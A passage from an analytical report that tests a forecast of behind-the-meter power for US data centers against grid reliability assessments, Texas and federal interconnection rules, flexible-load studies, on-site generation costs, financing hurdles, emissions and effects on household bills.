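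Announcements have also slowed, with the fossil pipeline growing only 1% in the second quarter of 2026 after double-digit growth in every quarter since May 2024. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and a slowdown now would not change supply in 2028. When PJM asked developers what they could build for its backstop purchase, most said their projects would open in the early 2030s, according to PJM's summary (2026).

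### National assessments and regional differences

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees grid reliability in the US and Canada. In its latest ten-year assessment, from January 2026, it forecast that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW over ten years, Utility Dive reports. That averages about 22 GW a year, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 15 GW a year of new accredited capacity in the US, rising to 20 GW or more. NERC expects winter peaks to rise even faster, by 246 GW, and solar farms produce little on winter mornings.

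NERC's demand forecast is much lower than SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual US data center additions will grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. At a constant growth rate, they would total about 236 GW over those five years, roughly as much growth as NERC expects from all customers in ten. NERC warns of shortages even at its lower forecast. The comparison is loose, because many of the data centers SemiAnalysis forecasts would not draw their power from the grid, and a completed data center may not use its full capacity at first.

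POWER Magazine reports that 13 areas in NERC's *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* face "elevated or high" risk over the next five years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues overstate this finding when they cite the assessment as showing that 13 of 23 areas face shortfalls over the next decade. High risk means that an area misses its reserve target or exceeds NERC's limits on expected shortages. Elevated risk generally means that it could run short in extreme weather. MISO, PJM, ERCOT and parts of the Pacific Northwest are at high risk. Each area's rating is the highest it reaches at any time from 2026 to 2030 (Moura and Hegerle, 2026), so an area can be among the 13 without being short by 2028.

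Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that even these ratings may exaggerate the danger. They say a fuller assessment would count more of the plants likely to connect and more of the power that regions can import from their neighbors, and would allow for the tendency of demand forecasts to run high. Counting the additional plants and imports would also raise headroom in a model like SemiAnalysis's, if the model leaves them out. But imports help only while the neighbors have power to spare, and a heat wave or cold snap can cover several regions at once.

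NERC's more recent seasonal outlooks were more favorable. It found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, though *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that analysts saw this as a reprieve. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC judged the grid better prepared for the 2026–27 winter than for the previous one, but warned about pipeline and transmission limits in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England. These outlooks cover plants and customers that are already connected, so they are of little use for estimating how much new load the grid could serve by 2028.

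Foley & Lardner's *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print* notes that several areas lowered their demand forecasts in 2026 because large loads were connecting more slowly than their developers had requested. This bears on SemiAnalysis's forecast because a grid can look healthier on paper when large customers are still waiting to connect.

The outlook also varies by region, which a single national date does not show. SemiAnalysis charts headroom for individual markets and writes that it turns negative by 2027 in "a growing set of subregions." New York's grid operator expects a statewide shortage to begin only in 2033, at about 0.2 GW, and to reach 1.85 GW by 2036, according to *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (Walton, 2026). MISO's outlook has improved because forecast additions now outpace demand growth, according to Utility Dive. These differences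 help developers only where they can build, and in July New York halted construction of large data centers for up to a year.

### When a shortage stops a data center

SemiAnalysis's subtraction treats the reserve target as a ceiling on new demand. In practice a data center can connect to a grid that has missed its target. PJM (2026) has no interconnection queue for large loads. It relies on utilities to submit the demand they expect, and then tries to buy enough capacity for the total. When it fails, the demand stays in the forecast. For 2028/29 the forecast includes about 7.3 GW more peak demand than the purchased capacity can support at the target:

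6.83 GW ÷ 0.9401 ≈ 7.3 GW

PJM requires 0.9401 gigawatts of accredited capacity for each gigawatt of peak demand. It writes that a shortage of this capacity means slimmer reserves and more risk, but not necessarily a failure to serve customers. PJM wanted the power to curtail large loads that arrive without matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

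State consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor want PJM to postpone the December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argue that going ahead would endanger reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

A region can't keep connecting customers this way for long. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model PJM under various levels of supply and demand. In the worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what its planning standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). Utilities and state regulators would probably slow new connections well before then. To get grid power, many developers must already post large deposits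 or commit to paying for new generation whether or not they use it.

Texas matters more than PJM for 2028, because Barkin and colleagues place 18 GW of that year's 62.2 GW of additions there. ERCOT doesn't buy capacity to meet a reserve target, so negative headroom there can't cause a capacity auction to fail. How much power a new site may draw depends on a study of the transmission system, and load flexibility or on-site generation can let the site open before new lines are ready. A shortage of generation would mainly raise prices and the risk of emergencies.

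The 15 GW a year is therefore better read as the load that new plants can support without thinner reserves, rather than the most the grid can connect. If regions accept thinner reserves, data centers might get another 7 GW from the grid in 2028, about as much as PJM's current excess. On the constant-growth path, with 42 GW of additions, that would cut the shortfall from 27 GW to 20 GW, just under half of the year's additions. With SemiAnalysis's later figure of 62.2 GW of additions, the shortfall would still be about 40 GW, or nearly two-thirds.

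## Studies and rules that could let the grid serve more

A grid that runs short on its worst summer evening has spare power in almost every other hour, because planners size plants and lines for peak demand. Average demand in the main US grid regions is only about 53% of the peak. A data center that could cut its grid use in the few worst hours might connect years before anyone builds a plant for it. If many data centers did this, the grid could carry much of the load that SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to serve.

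### How much load fits under the old peaks

The 53% figure comes from Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), who in *Rethinking Load Growth* estimated how much flexible load the existing US grid could take. The team, at Duke University, used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions that together serve 95% of the country's peak. For each region they took four steps:

1. Find the highest summer and winter demand in the nine years, and treat each as the most the grid can serve in that season.
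2. Add a new load that runs at the same level in every hour.
3. Whenever total demand would pass the seasonal peak, cut the new load by the excess.
4. Adjust the size of the new load until the energy lost to cuts, averaged over the nine years, equals a chosen share of what the load would use running nonstop.

| Share of energy cut | New load the 22 regions could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
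|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

For a data center that draws 1,000 MW, the 0.25% limit means giving up this much energy a year:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.0025 = 21,900 MWh

That equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, or an average cut of about a quarter over 85 hours. Some AI companies already accept more downtime. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designs many of its own AI data centers for 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours a year without power.

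The smallest Duke figure, 76 GW, exceeds the shortfall in the earlier illustration. With 15 GW of new grid capacity a year and constant growth in demand, data centers would be 42 GW short over 2027 and 2028 together, or 66 GW short using SemiAnalysis's later US figures. If SemiAnalysis is counting IT capacity, the shortfalls are roughly 50 GW and 75 GW of computing. At Shackelford's peak overhead of 1.4, 76 GW of grid load would supply about 54 GW of computing, enough to cover only the smaller shortfall.

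However, developers can use this room only once, and much of it is not where they plan to build. Norris and colleagues found 6.5 GW in ERCOT at the 0.25% limit and 14.7 GW at 1%, but SemiAnalysis expects developers to add 18 GW in Texas in 2028 alone. PJM has the most room, with 13.3 GW and 23.6 GW at the same limits. The data end in 2024, and every firm customer connected since then has used some of the room unless new plants were added with it.

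The most serious gap in the study is transmission. A region can have plenty of generation while the lines into one county are full, and Norris and colleagues did not model the lines. They warn that their totals do not accurately estimate how much load utilities could connect. They also ignored how quickly power plants can change their output and used peak demand as a stand-in for risk. Solar can push the riskiest hour past the peak in demand, so a data center that cut back only when demand passed the old record could run at full power through the riskiest hour.

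One simplification, however, lowers the study's estimate of how much new demand the grid could serve, because it ignores the reserves that regions hold above their highest past demand. This matters less in PJM, which has already missed its reserve target. The study is good evidence that a lack of power plants need not stop most flexible data centers from connecting, but much weaker evidence about how many could connect by 2028.

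### Who will agree to cut back

A data center can reduce its grid use by running its own generators or batteries, by moving work to another time or place, or by doing less work. Holbrook and colleagues would still classify a site that runs backup generators for 85 hours a year as grid-supplied, but the site would still buy generators. Widespread flexibility could therefore shrink the behind-the-meter share of new data centers much more than it shrinks the equipment market.

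The early trials are encouraging, but most involved computing that is unusually easy to delay or interrupt. Norris and colleagues describe how Google postponed non-urgent tasks during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In Texas, operators had registered more than 750 MW of "data mining" load that ERCOT could turn down. One cryptocurrency company at times cut its demand by 95%, and in one month it earned more from such programs than from mining.

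Unlike cryptocurrency miners, AI companies have customers waiting for answers when they run finished models. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that this work accounts for 60% of a model's yearly energy footprint, while training, which is easier to pause, accounts for 30%. Batteries could protect the work that can't wait, since the average cut at the tighter limits lasts around two hours.

SemiAnalysis accepts that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but expects contracts and regulation to slow its adoption. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite PJM's condition that grid operators must be able to dispatch flexible load through the market, as they dispatch power plants. If operators can call on it only manually, in an emergency, planners have less reason to count on it when deciding how much new load to accept. A developer who leases a building to an AI company also needs that tenant's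 consent before promising a utility any cuts.

Regulators' decisions so far only partly support this view. FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan, as Howland reported. But it has approved a non-firm transmission service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central US, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Non-firm service lets the operator interrupt the customer when the grid is strained. Norris and colleagues found room for 7.7 GW in SPP at the 0.25% limit, so the new service could matter before 2028 if developers choose to build there.

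Google is a partial test of whether a hyperscaler can grow without on-site gas. Holbrook and colleagues report that it is deploying very large amounts of renewables and batteries at sites that stay connected to the grid. A wind or solar farm supplies energy through most of the year, and batteries can cover short shortages, so the site draws less from the grid when it is most strained. But Google is also turning to gas. Besides its off-grid turbines in Texas, it plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming, paired with more than 1 GW of large gas turbines. The grid-connected approach evidently works in some places, but Google no longer relies on it everywhere.

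### One site under the Texas rules

Texas has gone furthest in writing rules for data centers that are partly on the grid. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on large loads, which state regulators approved on June 18, sets up a one-time study called Batch Zero. ERCOT will study all qualifying projects together, instead of having each utility study each request separately. It will then tell each developer how many megawatts its project may draw in each of the next six years, and developers will have 30 days to sign an agreement. By June 1, 2027, ERCOT must list the new lines and equipment that the signed projects need.

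That date leaves little time to build anything for 2028. If construction started then and took the 18 to 60 months that American Transmission Company allows for a line extension, it would finish between December 2028 and mid-2032. Until then, Batch Zero can mostly just allocate capacity on lines that exist or are already under way. Demand for that capacity is heavy, with CenterPoint, the Houston-area utility, alone expecting 14 GW of projects to qualify, according to Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*.

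A developer might want 1,000 MW in 2028 at a site where the lines can dependably deliver only 100 MW until ERCOT completes its upgrades. An ordinary firm connection would let the data center open at a tenth of its planned capacity, but Texas offers four other arrangements.

In a **private use network**, the developer puts the data center and its own 1,200 MW plant behind a single connection, and ERCOT meters only the difference between them. The plant can power the whole data center. But if the developer also wants the grid to take over when the plant fails, the lines must be able to deliver 1,000 MW, so the site would still have to wait for the upgrades.

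In a **withdrawal-limited private use network**, the developer accepts an enforced 100 MW cap on grid withdrawals until the upgrades arrive. The site can start with 100 MW from the grid and grow as its generators come online. It can serve 400 MW of load with 300 MW of generation running, and needs 900 MW running to reach full size.

A second *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT explains how the cap works. If a 50 MW generator fails at full load and the site's draw jumps to 150 MW, the operator has one minute to bring the draw back to 100 MW by raising other generators, discharging batteries or shedding load. If it takes longer, ERCOT may suspend all or part of the site. The parties can leave the arrangement only after ERCOT confirms that all the lines needed to serve the full load are running.

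As a **controllable load**, the data center connects at its full 1,000 MW and the developer builds no plant. In return, ERCOT can reduce the site's power use in real time when the lines are overloaded. The limit at this site could fall to 100 MW, although ERCOT would raise it as it adds transmission. The cost to the developer depends on how many hours a year ERCOT imposes these cuts. A few dozen hours would resemble the Duke scenario, while several hundred would be hard to accept without batteries or generators.

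**Netting against an existing plant** means building a data center beside a power station that already supplies the grid and subtracting the data center's use from the station's output. The site may need little from the wider grid, but the grid loses up to 1,000 MW it used to receive. Texas Senate Bill 6 therefore requires a review if the station was already operating on its own by September 1, 2025. ERCOT studies the effect on the grid, and the state's Public Utility Commission can approve the deal, refuse it or attach conditions.

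By May 2026 the commission had approved two such deals, one of which pairs a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County with a 760 MW data center. Holbrook and colleagues report that in both deals, ERCOT can order the data center to cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. These conditions make netting a form of load flexibility, because the grid goes without the plant in ordinary hours but can get it back in an emergency.

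In Texas, ERCOT first proposed the controllable-load option on April 17 and the withdrawal-limited network on May 2, and both had final approval by June 18. This speed counts against SemiAnalysis's view that regulation will be slow. However, while the withdrawal-limited network took effect in July, the controllable-load option still needs 8 to 12 months of software work, which ERCOT has scheduled as a 2027 priority. For now, this gives developers who bring a power plant a head start over those who offer flexible demand.

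On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections in ERCOT pending an audit that BNEF estimated could delay 49.8 GW of load (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

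The audit could eventually help serious developers by removing speculative requests ahead of them. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said speculation had inflated connection queues across the country, especially in ERCOT, according to Howland (2026) in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. Other changes may keep weaker projects in the queue. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that in September the state dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to start drawing power.

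### Behind the meter without leaving the grid

The four arrangements add very different amounts to a count of behind-the-meter power, even though all keep the site connected to the grid. The table shows the 1,000 MW site at full load.

| Arrangement | From the grid | From the plant at the site | New generation needed | Behind the meter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private use network | 0 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,200 MW | Yes |
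| Withdrawal-limited network | 100 MW | 900 MW | 900 MW plus spares | Yes |
| Controllable load | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | None | No |
| Netting, existing plant | 0 MW | 1,000 MW | None | Yes, by its wiring |

If hybrids count, SemiAnalysis's forecast could come true without many data centers leaving the grid. If developers built all 18 GW of the Texas capacity due in 2028 as withdrawal-limited networks with a 10% cap on grid withdrawals, the behind-the-meter total would rise by 18 GW counted by site, or 16.2 GW counted by power supplied. Every site would still be connected to the grid.

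The withdrawal-limited network does little to weaken the forecast, because a 100 MW grid supply replaces at most a tenth of the generation that an islanded site would need, not counting spares. The network may help other customers, because the site can sell surplus power to the grid, up to an export limit that ERCOT sets separately.

Netting is harder to classify because it puts a data center behind a plant's meter without requiring new engines. It would raise the behind-the-meter share but not add to the equipment market in SemiAnalysis's forecast. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 GW of such projects in ERCOT. The largest, a 1.2 GW Amazon load beside Vistra's Comanche Peak nuclear plant, will not reach full capacity until 2032. The projects announced so far are too small to account for much of a 40 GW total.

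Only the controllable load option would clearly let a large site use grid power instead of behind-the-meter power. The effect of flexibility on the forecast will depend on whether developers choose it over building their own power plants once ERCOT's software is ready.

### Federal rules and the 2028 deadline

Texas can write its own connection rules because FERC has little authority over ERCOT. Elsewhere, FERC has been pressing grid operators to change theirs. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules and create new transmission services for data centers located at power plants. This could save developers time, because an existing plant already has a strong connection to the grid. But it would not by itself give PJM more power, since a data center that takes over an existing plant's output adds demand without adding supply. The order could add supply by 2028 only where it leads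 someone to build a new plant, and that developer would need turbines already on order.

FERC also opened a rulemaking, RM26-4, at the Energy Department's direction, on connecting loads above 20 MW faster. On June 18, 2026, it issued "show-cause" orders, which require regional operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to provide them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

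The operators had filed their proposals by mid-November. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexibility, clearer costs and rules for customers who bring their own capacity (Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Even if FERC approved PJM's plan immediately, a review starting in early 2027 would end in early 2028. That leaves time to connect a site that needs no major upgrades, but not one waiting for a new line or power plant. *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (Savalia, 2026) argues that customers who arrive ready to cut their demand when needed will get power first. That seems right for 2028, since cutting demand is the only remedy that doesn't require several years of construction.

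PJM's Expedited Interconnection Track, which FERC accepted on June 12, 2026, promises selected power plants a study of roughly ten months. A project that began the study immediately would finish it around April 2027, with 20 months left before the end of 2028. A developer who already had a turbine and a transformer might bring a plant online by then, but one who ordered them only after the study would wait three to four years for delivery, until at least 2030.

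## What on-site power costs and what waiting costs

A developer deciding whether to build a power plant must weigh the extra cost of generating electricity on site against the income lost while waiting for a grid connection. The extra cost is probably a few hundred million dollars a year for each gigawatt of computing. The lost income can be many times that, but it depends on which company's income is counted and whether that company has already bought the chips.

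### The cost of a megawatt-hour

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an islanded power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. A deal between Chevron and Microsoft suggests this is roughly right. According to *Your Electric Bill Isn’t Actually Subsidizing New Data Centers*, Chevron's 2.67 GW gas plant in West Texas will cost more than $7 billion. At Shackelford's overbuild ratio of 1.64, that is $4.3 billion or more per gigawatt of IT capacity.

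The estimate below is for a site with 1 GW of IT capacity and 1.64 GW of gas engines. It assumes the site draws 1 GW on average, because the computers rarely all run at full power and cooling demand peaks only on hot days. At that average, the site uses 8.76 million MWh a year, about 61% of what the engines could produce.

**Capital.** Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual report from the investment bank, assumes that power plant owners borrow 60% of the cost at 8% and raise the rest from shareholders who expect 12%. The average is 9.6% before tax. Repaying $5 billion over ten years at that rate takes about $800 million a year:

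$800 million ÷ 8.76 million MWh ≈ $91 per MWh

**Fuel.** Engines burn about 8.5 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per MWh. At Lazard's gas price of $3.45 per MMBtu:

8.5 × $3.45 ≈ $29 per MWh

Operation and maintenance come to about $7 per MWh here, based on Lazard's mid-range rates for gas peaking plants, which run only when demand is high. That figure is probably too low for engines that run all year.

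| Cost per MWh | Repayment over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $149 | $91 | $65 |
| Fuel | $29 | $29 | $29 |
| Operation and maintenance | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Total | $185 | $127 | $101 |

Idle capacity accounts for about $36 of the $91 capital cost in the ten-year case, because the same plant running at full output all the time would spread its cost over 14.4 million MWh. Spare engines make up around $11 of the $36, and the rest is for engines that the site needs only at its peak.

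The five-year total overstates the cost because it gives the plant no value afterwards, although the owner could sell the engines or keep them as backup. The 20-year total understates it by leaving out a rebuild. Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026) estimates that engines running continuously need rebuilding about every ten years. The average cost of their power falls into the $80s per MWh by year nine, then jumps back to around $100.

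Lazard's own totals are $51 to $129 per MWh for combined-cycle plants and $144 to $276 for peaking plants, but neither range fits a data center. The peaking plants are expensive mainly because they run only 10% to 15% of the time. At 61%, the same plants would cost about $65 to $82 per MWh, which is still well below $127 because Lazard assumes a cheaper plant with a 30-year life. The low end for combined-cycle plants is also out of date for new buyers. Lazard reports quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for plants opening after 2028, up from $1,450 to $2,100 in its main estimate. At those prices, their power would cost about $107 per MWh.

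*Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, warns that comparing technologies directly by levelized cost is misleading. For a data center, the main factor this measure leaves out is when a plant opens, since a cheap plant that opens in 2032 can't supply power in 2028.

### The premium over grid power

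Rabobank puts the average US industrial price for grid power at about $86 per MWh in 2025. It estimates that on-site power costs $107 per MWh from engines and $101 from a combined-cycle plant after five years of operation. Both on-site estimates are far below the $185 in the table, probably because they leave out spare engines and a return for investors, neither of which Rabobank mentions when describing its method. An earlier Rabobank report does allow for overbuilding of 40% to 65%. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) estimates $100 to $165 for on-site gas and $90 to $95 for the grid.

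With grid power at $90, the ten-year case carries a premium of $37 per MWh:

$37 × 8.76 million MWh ≈ $324 million a year

Rabobank's ranges imply a premium of about $40 million to $660 million. The true premium may be smaller for a new customer, because an average industrial price reflects old plants and lines, while a utility may charge a new data center for building new ones. A grid-connected site also usually buys backup generators, which an on-site plant can replace. But S&P Global (2026) points out that an operator that builds its own plant takes on the risk that the plant will cost more or work less well than planned.

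### Who earns what from a gigawatt

SemiAnalysis has published two figures for the yearly income from a gigawatt, which differ widely because they measure the income of different companies. An AI lab such as Anthropic sells the output of its models. It often rents the chips from a cloud company, which may lease the building from a developer and buy electricity from a power company.

Holbrook and colleagues write that a lab *can* earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt from running its models for paying customers. The cloud company, in effect the lab's landlord, earns $10 to $12 billion, according to Pandey and colleagues. The two sums can't be added, because the lab pays the landlord out of its own revenue. Dividing the cost of the power plant by each gives:

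$5 billion ÷ $100 billion × 365 days ≈ 18 days

$5 billion ÷ $10–12 billion × 12 months ≈ 5 to 6 months

Holbrook and colleagues give 20 days for the lab, which matches a calculation based on the lab's 90% gross margin rather than its revenue. The landlord's figure has more support, but Cleanview, which gives exactly the same range, may have taken it from SemiAnalysis.

### What happens when chips and falling prices enter the sum

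These payback periods count all of the data center's income as a return on the power plant, even though the data center costs far more than the plant. Jigar Shah, a clean-energy investor who used to run the US Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, told Roberts (2026), in *Doing data centers the not-dumb way*, that a gigawatt data center full of Nvidia chips can cost up to $50 billion. Spread over five years without interest, that is $10 billion a year, nearly all of the landlord's revenue.

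The value of early power to the landlord therefore depends on whether it has already bought the chips. If it has, each year of waiting costs it the full revenue of about $11 billion. If it can postpone the purchase, it loses only the profit, about $1 billion a year on these figures. Interest would reduce that profit, and buildings that outlast the chips would raise it.

The premium of $324 million a year adds up to $3.2 billion over ten years. A landlord with idle chips recovers that if on-site power arrives three and a half months before grid power would. A landlord who can postpone buying the chips recovers it only if on-site power arrives more than three years earlier, which can happen where the wait for the grid is long.

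The chip bill matters less to the lab. A 90% margin on $100 billion of revenue leaves about $10 billion in direct costs, roughly what the landlord charges for the chips, building and power. The lab's payback depends much more on the price of its product and how much it sells. The next table keeps costs fixed at $10 billion.

| Lab's situation | Yearly revenue | Left after direct costs | Time to cover a $5 billion plant |
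|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's figures | $100 billion | $90 billion | 20 days |
| Half the capacity idle | $50 billion | $40 billion | 46 days |
| Half idle and prices halved | $25 billion | $15 billion | 4 months |
| Prices down 90%, sales volume unchanged | $10 billion | $0 | Never |

Gross margin also leaves out the cost of research, staff and the computing used to train new models, which earns nothing directly. The 20-day payback is therefore a best case at current prices, and a poor guide to a plant that opens in 2028 and needs ten years of income. But a lab could lose three quarters of its expected revenue and still recover the cost of the plant within months. SemiAnalysis is right that the price of electricity will rarely stop a lab that can sell what it computes.

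### The critics' case

SemiAnalysis quotes its critics without naming them. One quote, "literally the dumbest thing," comes from Shah's interview with Roberts. He was describing off-grid sites that, by his account, install 50% extra capacity so that a third of their turbines can be broken at any time. Shah said rapid swings in AI computing wear out turbine shafts in ten months instead of seven years. He also said companies go ahead anyway because, with $12 billion a year at stake, they don't care about a $200 million problem, which is close to SemiAnalysis's own argument.

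The phrase "science experiment" comes from Tim Hade of Voltus, which pays businesses to use less power when the grid is strained. He used it in *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, a Latitude Media podcast episode about the 40 GW forecast. Hade argued that most of the difficulty lies in the electrical equipment between the power plant and the computers, and that too few people know how to build it. "Dark Gigawatts" comes from Christian Okoye of the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, who told Axios that off-grid data centers could resemble the unused fiber-optic cable left over from the dotcom bust.

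Shah and Hade have a commercial interest in the alternatives, as SemiAnalysis does in on-site power. Their cost argument is the weaker part of their case. Shah says that engineers keep finding missing parts, such as batteries or supercapacitors, that each add $10 per MWh. For a 1 GW site, each would cost about $88 million a year, so even five would equal only 4% of the landlord's revenue.

Unreliable power is a bigger threat. Losing 1% of the year's computing costs the landlord about $110 million, or $13 per MWh, unless its tenant accepts the interruptions. Opening a plant late is even worse because each month of delay forfeits about $900 million if the chips have already been bought.

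The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has similar doubts. It estimates that on-site gas plants must be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve. It also questions whether on-site power is faster when many developers are competing for scarce turbines. Developers who wait as long for turbines as they would for a grid connection pay the premium without getting power sooner. SemiAnalysis replies that buyers have turned to engines and fuel cells, which are easier to get.

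### Why nobody wants to commit first

A project can be profitable on paper and still fail to raise money. Holbrook and colleagues describe a deadlock among three parties:

- Lenders want a long-term power contract with a financially strong tenant before they lend.
- Tenants want a credible design and opening date before they sign.
- Developers need money for equipment deposits before they can offer a credible date.

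While developers wait, other buyers take the equipment and the opening date slips further. Grid-connected projects used to avoid this problem because a developer could secure a connection for a few million dollars and look for a tenant afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues argue that the grid has lost this advantage because a new gigawatt-scale customer now needs new generating capacity, whether on the grid or on site.

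xAI broke the deadlock by acting as developer and tenant at once and, SemiAnalysis thinks, paying with shareholders' money. Some large developers instead build the data center and power plant together and lease them as one package, at a cost that often exceeds $20 billion per gigawatt before chips. Elsewhere a data center developer and a power developer find a tenant together, but the tenant signs a separate contract with each. If the power plant is late, the tenant may have to pay for a finished building it can't use.

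Another option is to use a power-as-a-service company such as VoltaGrid, which buys, installs and runs the generators and sells the electricity under a long-term contract that guarantees capacity and uptime. The data center developer doesn't have to finance a power plant, and the tenant gets a supplier with equipment on order and a track record it can check. The supplier can also start with leased generators and gas delivered by truck while it waits for a pipeline.

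This moves the risk to the supplier, which will charge for it and still needs a customer its lenders trust. Rabobank reports that suppliers of bridge power include early termination terms in their contracts, which suits a tenant expecting a grid connection but gives lenders less certainty. Chevron's 20-year contract with Microsoft makes the plant easier to finance but commits Microsoft to gas long after a grid connection might have arrived.

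Holbrook and colleagues count over $150 billion in contracts between OpenAI and Oracle at two campuses that depend on on-site power, so Shah's claim to Latitude Media that all the major data center investors have refused to finance off-grid sites is too strong. Okoye's narrower point, that investors lack data on how reliable these sites are, is harder to dismiss. Axios reports that S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of its data center spending, which includes on-site power. Financing may therefore be a bigger obstacle to reaching the forecast 40 gigawatts than the cost of electricity.

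### Carbon emissions

The buyer's calculation leaves out the harm that the plants' emissions do to other people. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, a Bloomberg analysis by Day and Chediak (2026), covers 99 proposed on-site plants with 126 GW of nameplate capacity. It estimates that the plants would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 60% of capacity. The US power industry emitted 1,485 million tons in 2025, so the plants would add about a fifth to that total, or more than a third if they ran at full capacity. Day and Chediak expect that developers will not build all of them.

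The SemiAnalysis forecast implies a smaller increase. If its 40 GW means IT capacity, it needs about 66 GW of generators:

318 million tons × 66 ÷ 126 ≈ 167 million tons a year

That is 11% of the industry's 2025 emissions, but it is a gross figure, because the same data centers would also cause emissions if they used the grid. Day and Chediak's numbers imply that on-site plants emit 0.48 tons per MWh, compared with a US average of about 0.35. The net increase could therefore be much smaller than 11%, unless nobody would build the data centers without on-site power.

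A carbon price would probably not deter many developers from building on-site power. At $60 a ton, the top of the range Lazard tests, it would add just under $30 per MWh to the cost of power from the plant in the earlier estimate, or about $260 million a year.

### Gas prices and household bills

A data center with no grid connection still buys gas from the same market as the power plants that serve households. Holbrook and colleagues report that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, an average output of 40 GW would take 8 billion cubic feet a day, eight times the capacity of the pipeline Energy Transfer is building to supply new gas plants in Louisiana.

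How much this would raise gas prices is uncertain, partly because other demand is growing too. Bates White's *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026) predicts that rising gas exports will push up domestic prices. Each $1 per MMBtu increase in the gas price adds about $6.50 per MWh to the fuel cost of an efficient combined-cycle plant. A household that uses 10 MWh a year, all from such plants, would pay about $65 more a year. The 1 GW site in the earlier example would pay about $74 million more a year, which it could easily afford.

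On-site plants also compete with utilities for equipment. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* that the IEA found demand from data centers, mostly in the US, is limiting the supply of turbines to the rest of the world. Utilities that pay more for turbines generally pass the cost on to their customers.

Supporters of on-site power say it protects households because the data center pays for its own plant. Shah says it does the opposite, because the data center drives up equipment prices and contributes nothing to the cost of the shared grid. Which effect is larger depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 million MWh, so it must recover $100 per MWh. A 1 GW data center would add 8.76 million MWh of sales:

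- If existing plants and lines can serve it, the fixed cost falls to $92 per MWh.
- If the utility must spend another $2 billion a year to serve it, the fixed cost rises to $110.

The break-even point is $876 million a year in new spending. The IEA finds that growing demand can lower prices where supply is plentiful and raise them where it is tight. Regulators can protect households by charging data centers for whatever utilities build to serve them.

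On-site power is therefore most likely to help households in places like PJM, where capacity is already short. Rabobank notes that PJM's capacity price reached $333 per megawatt-day for 2027/28, compared with about $29 in an earlier auction. Where the grid has room, a data center that stays off it doesn't help other customers pay the grid's fixed costs. A bridge site can spare the grid during the shortage and share those costs later, provided the utility doesn't have to build an expensive new connection that the site then hardly uses.

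## Other forecasts and surveys

The need for on-site power depends first on how many data centers developers build. Other forecasters also expect rapid growth, but their estimates of the total and of the share that will bypass the grid vary widely.

### How much developers will build

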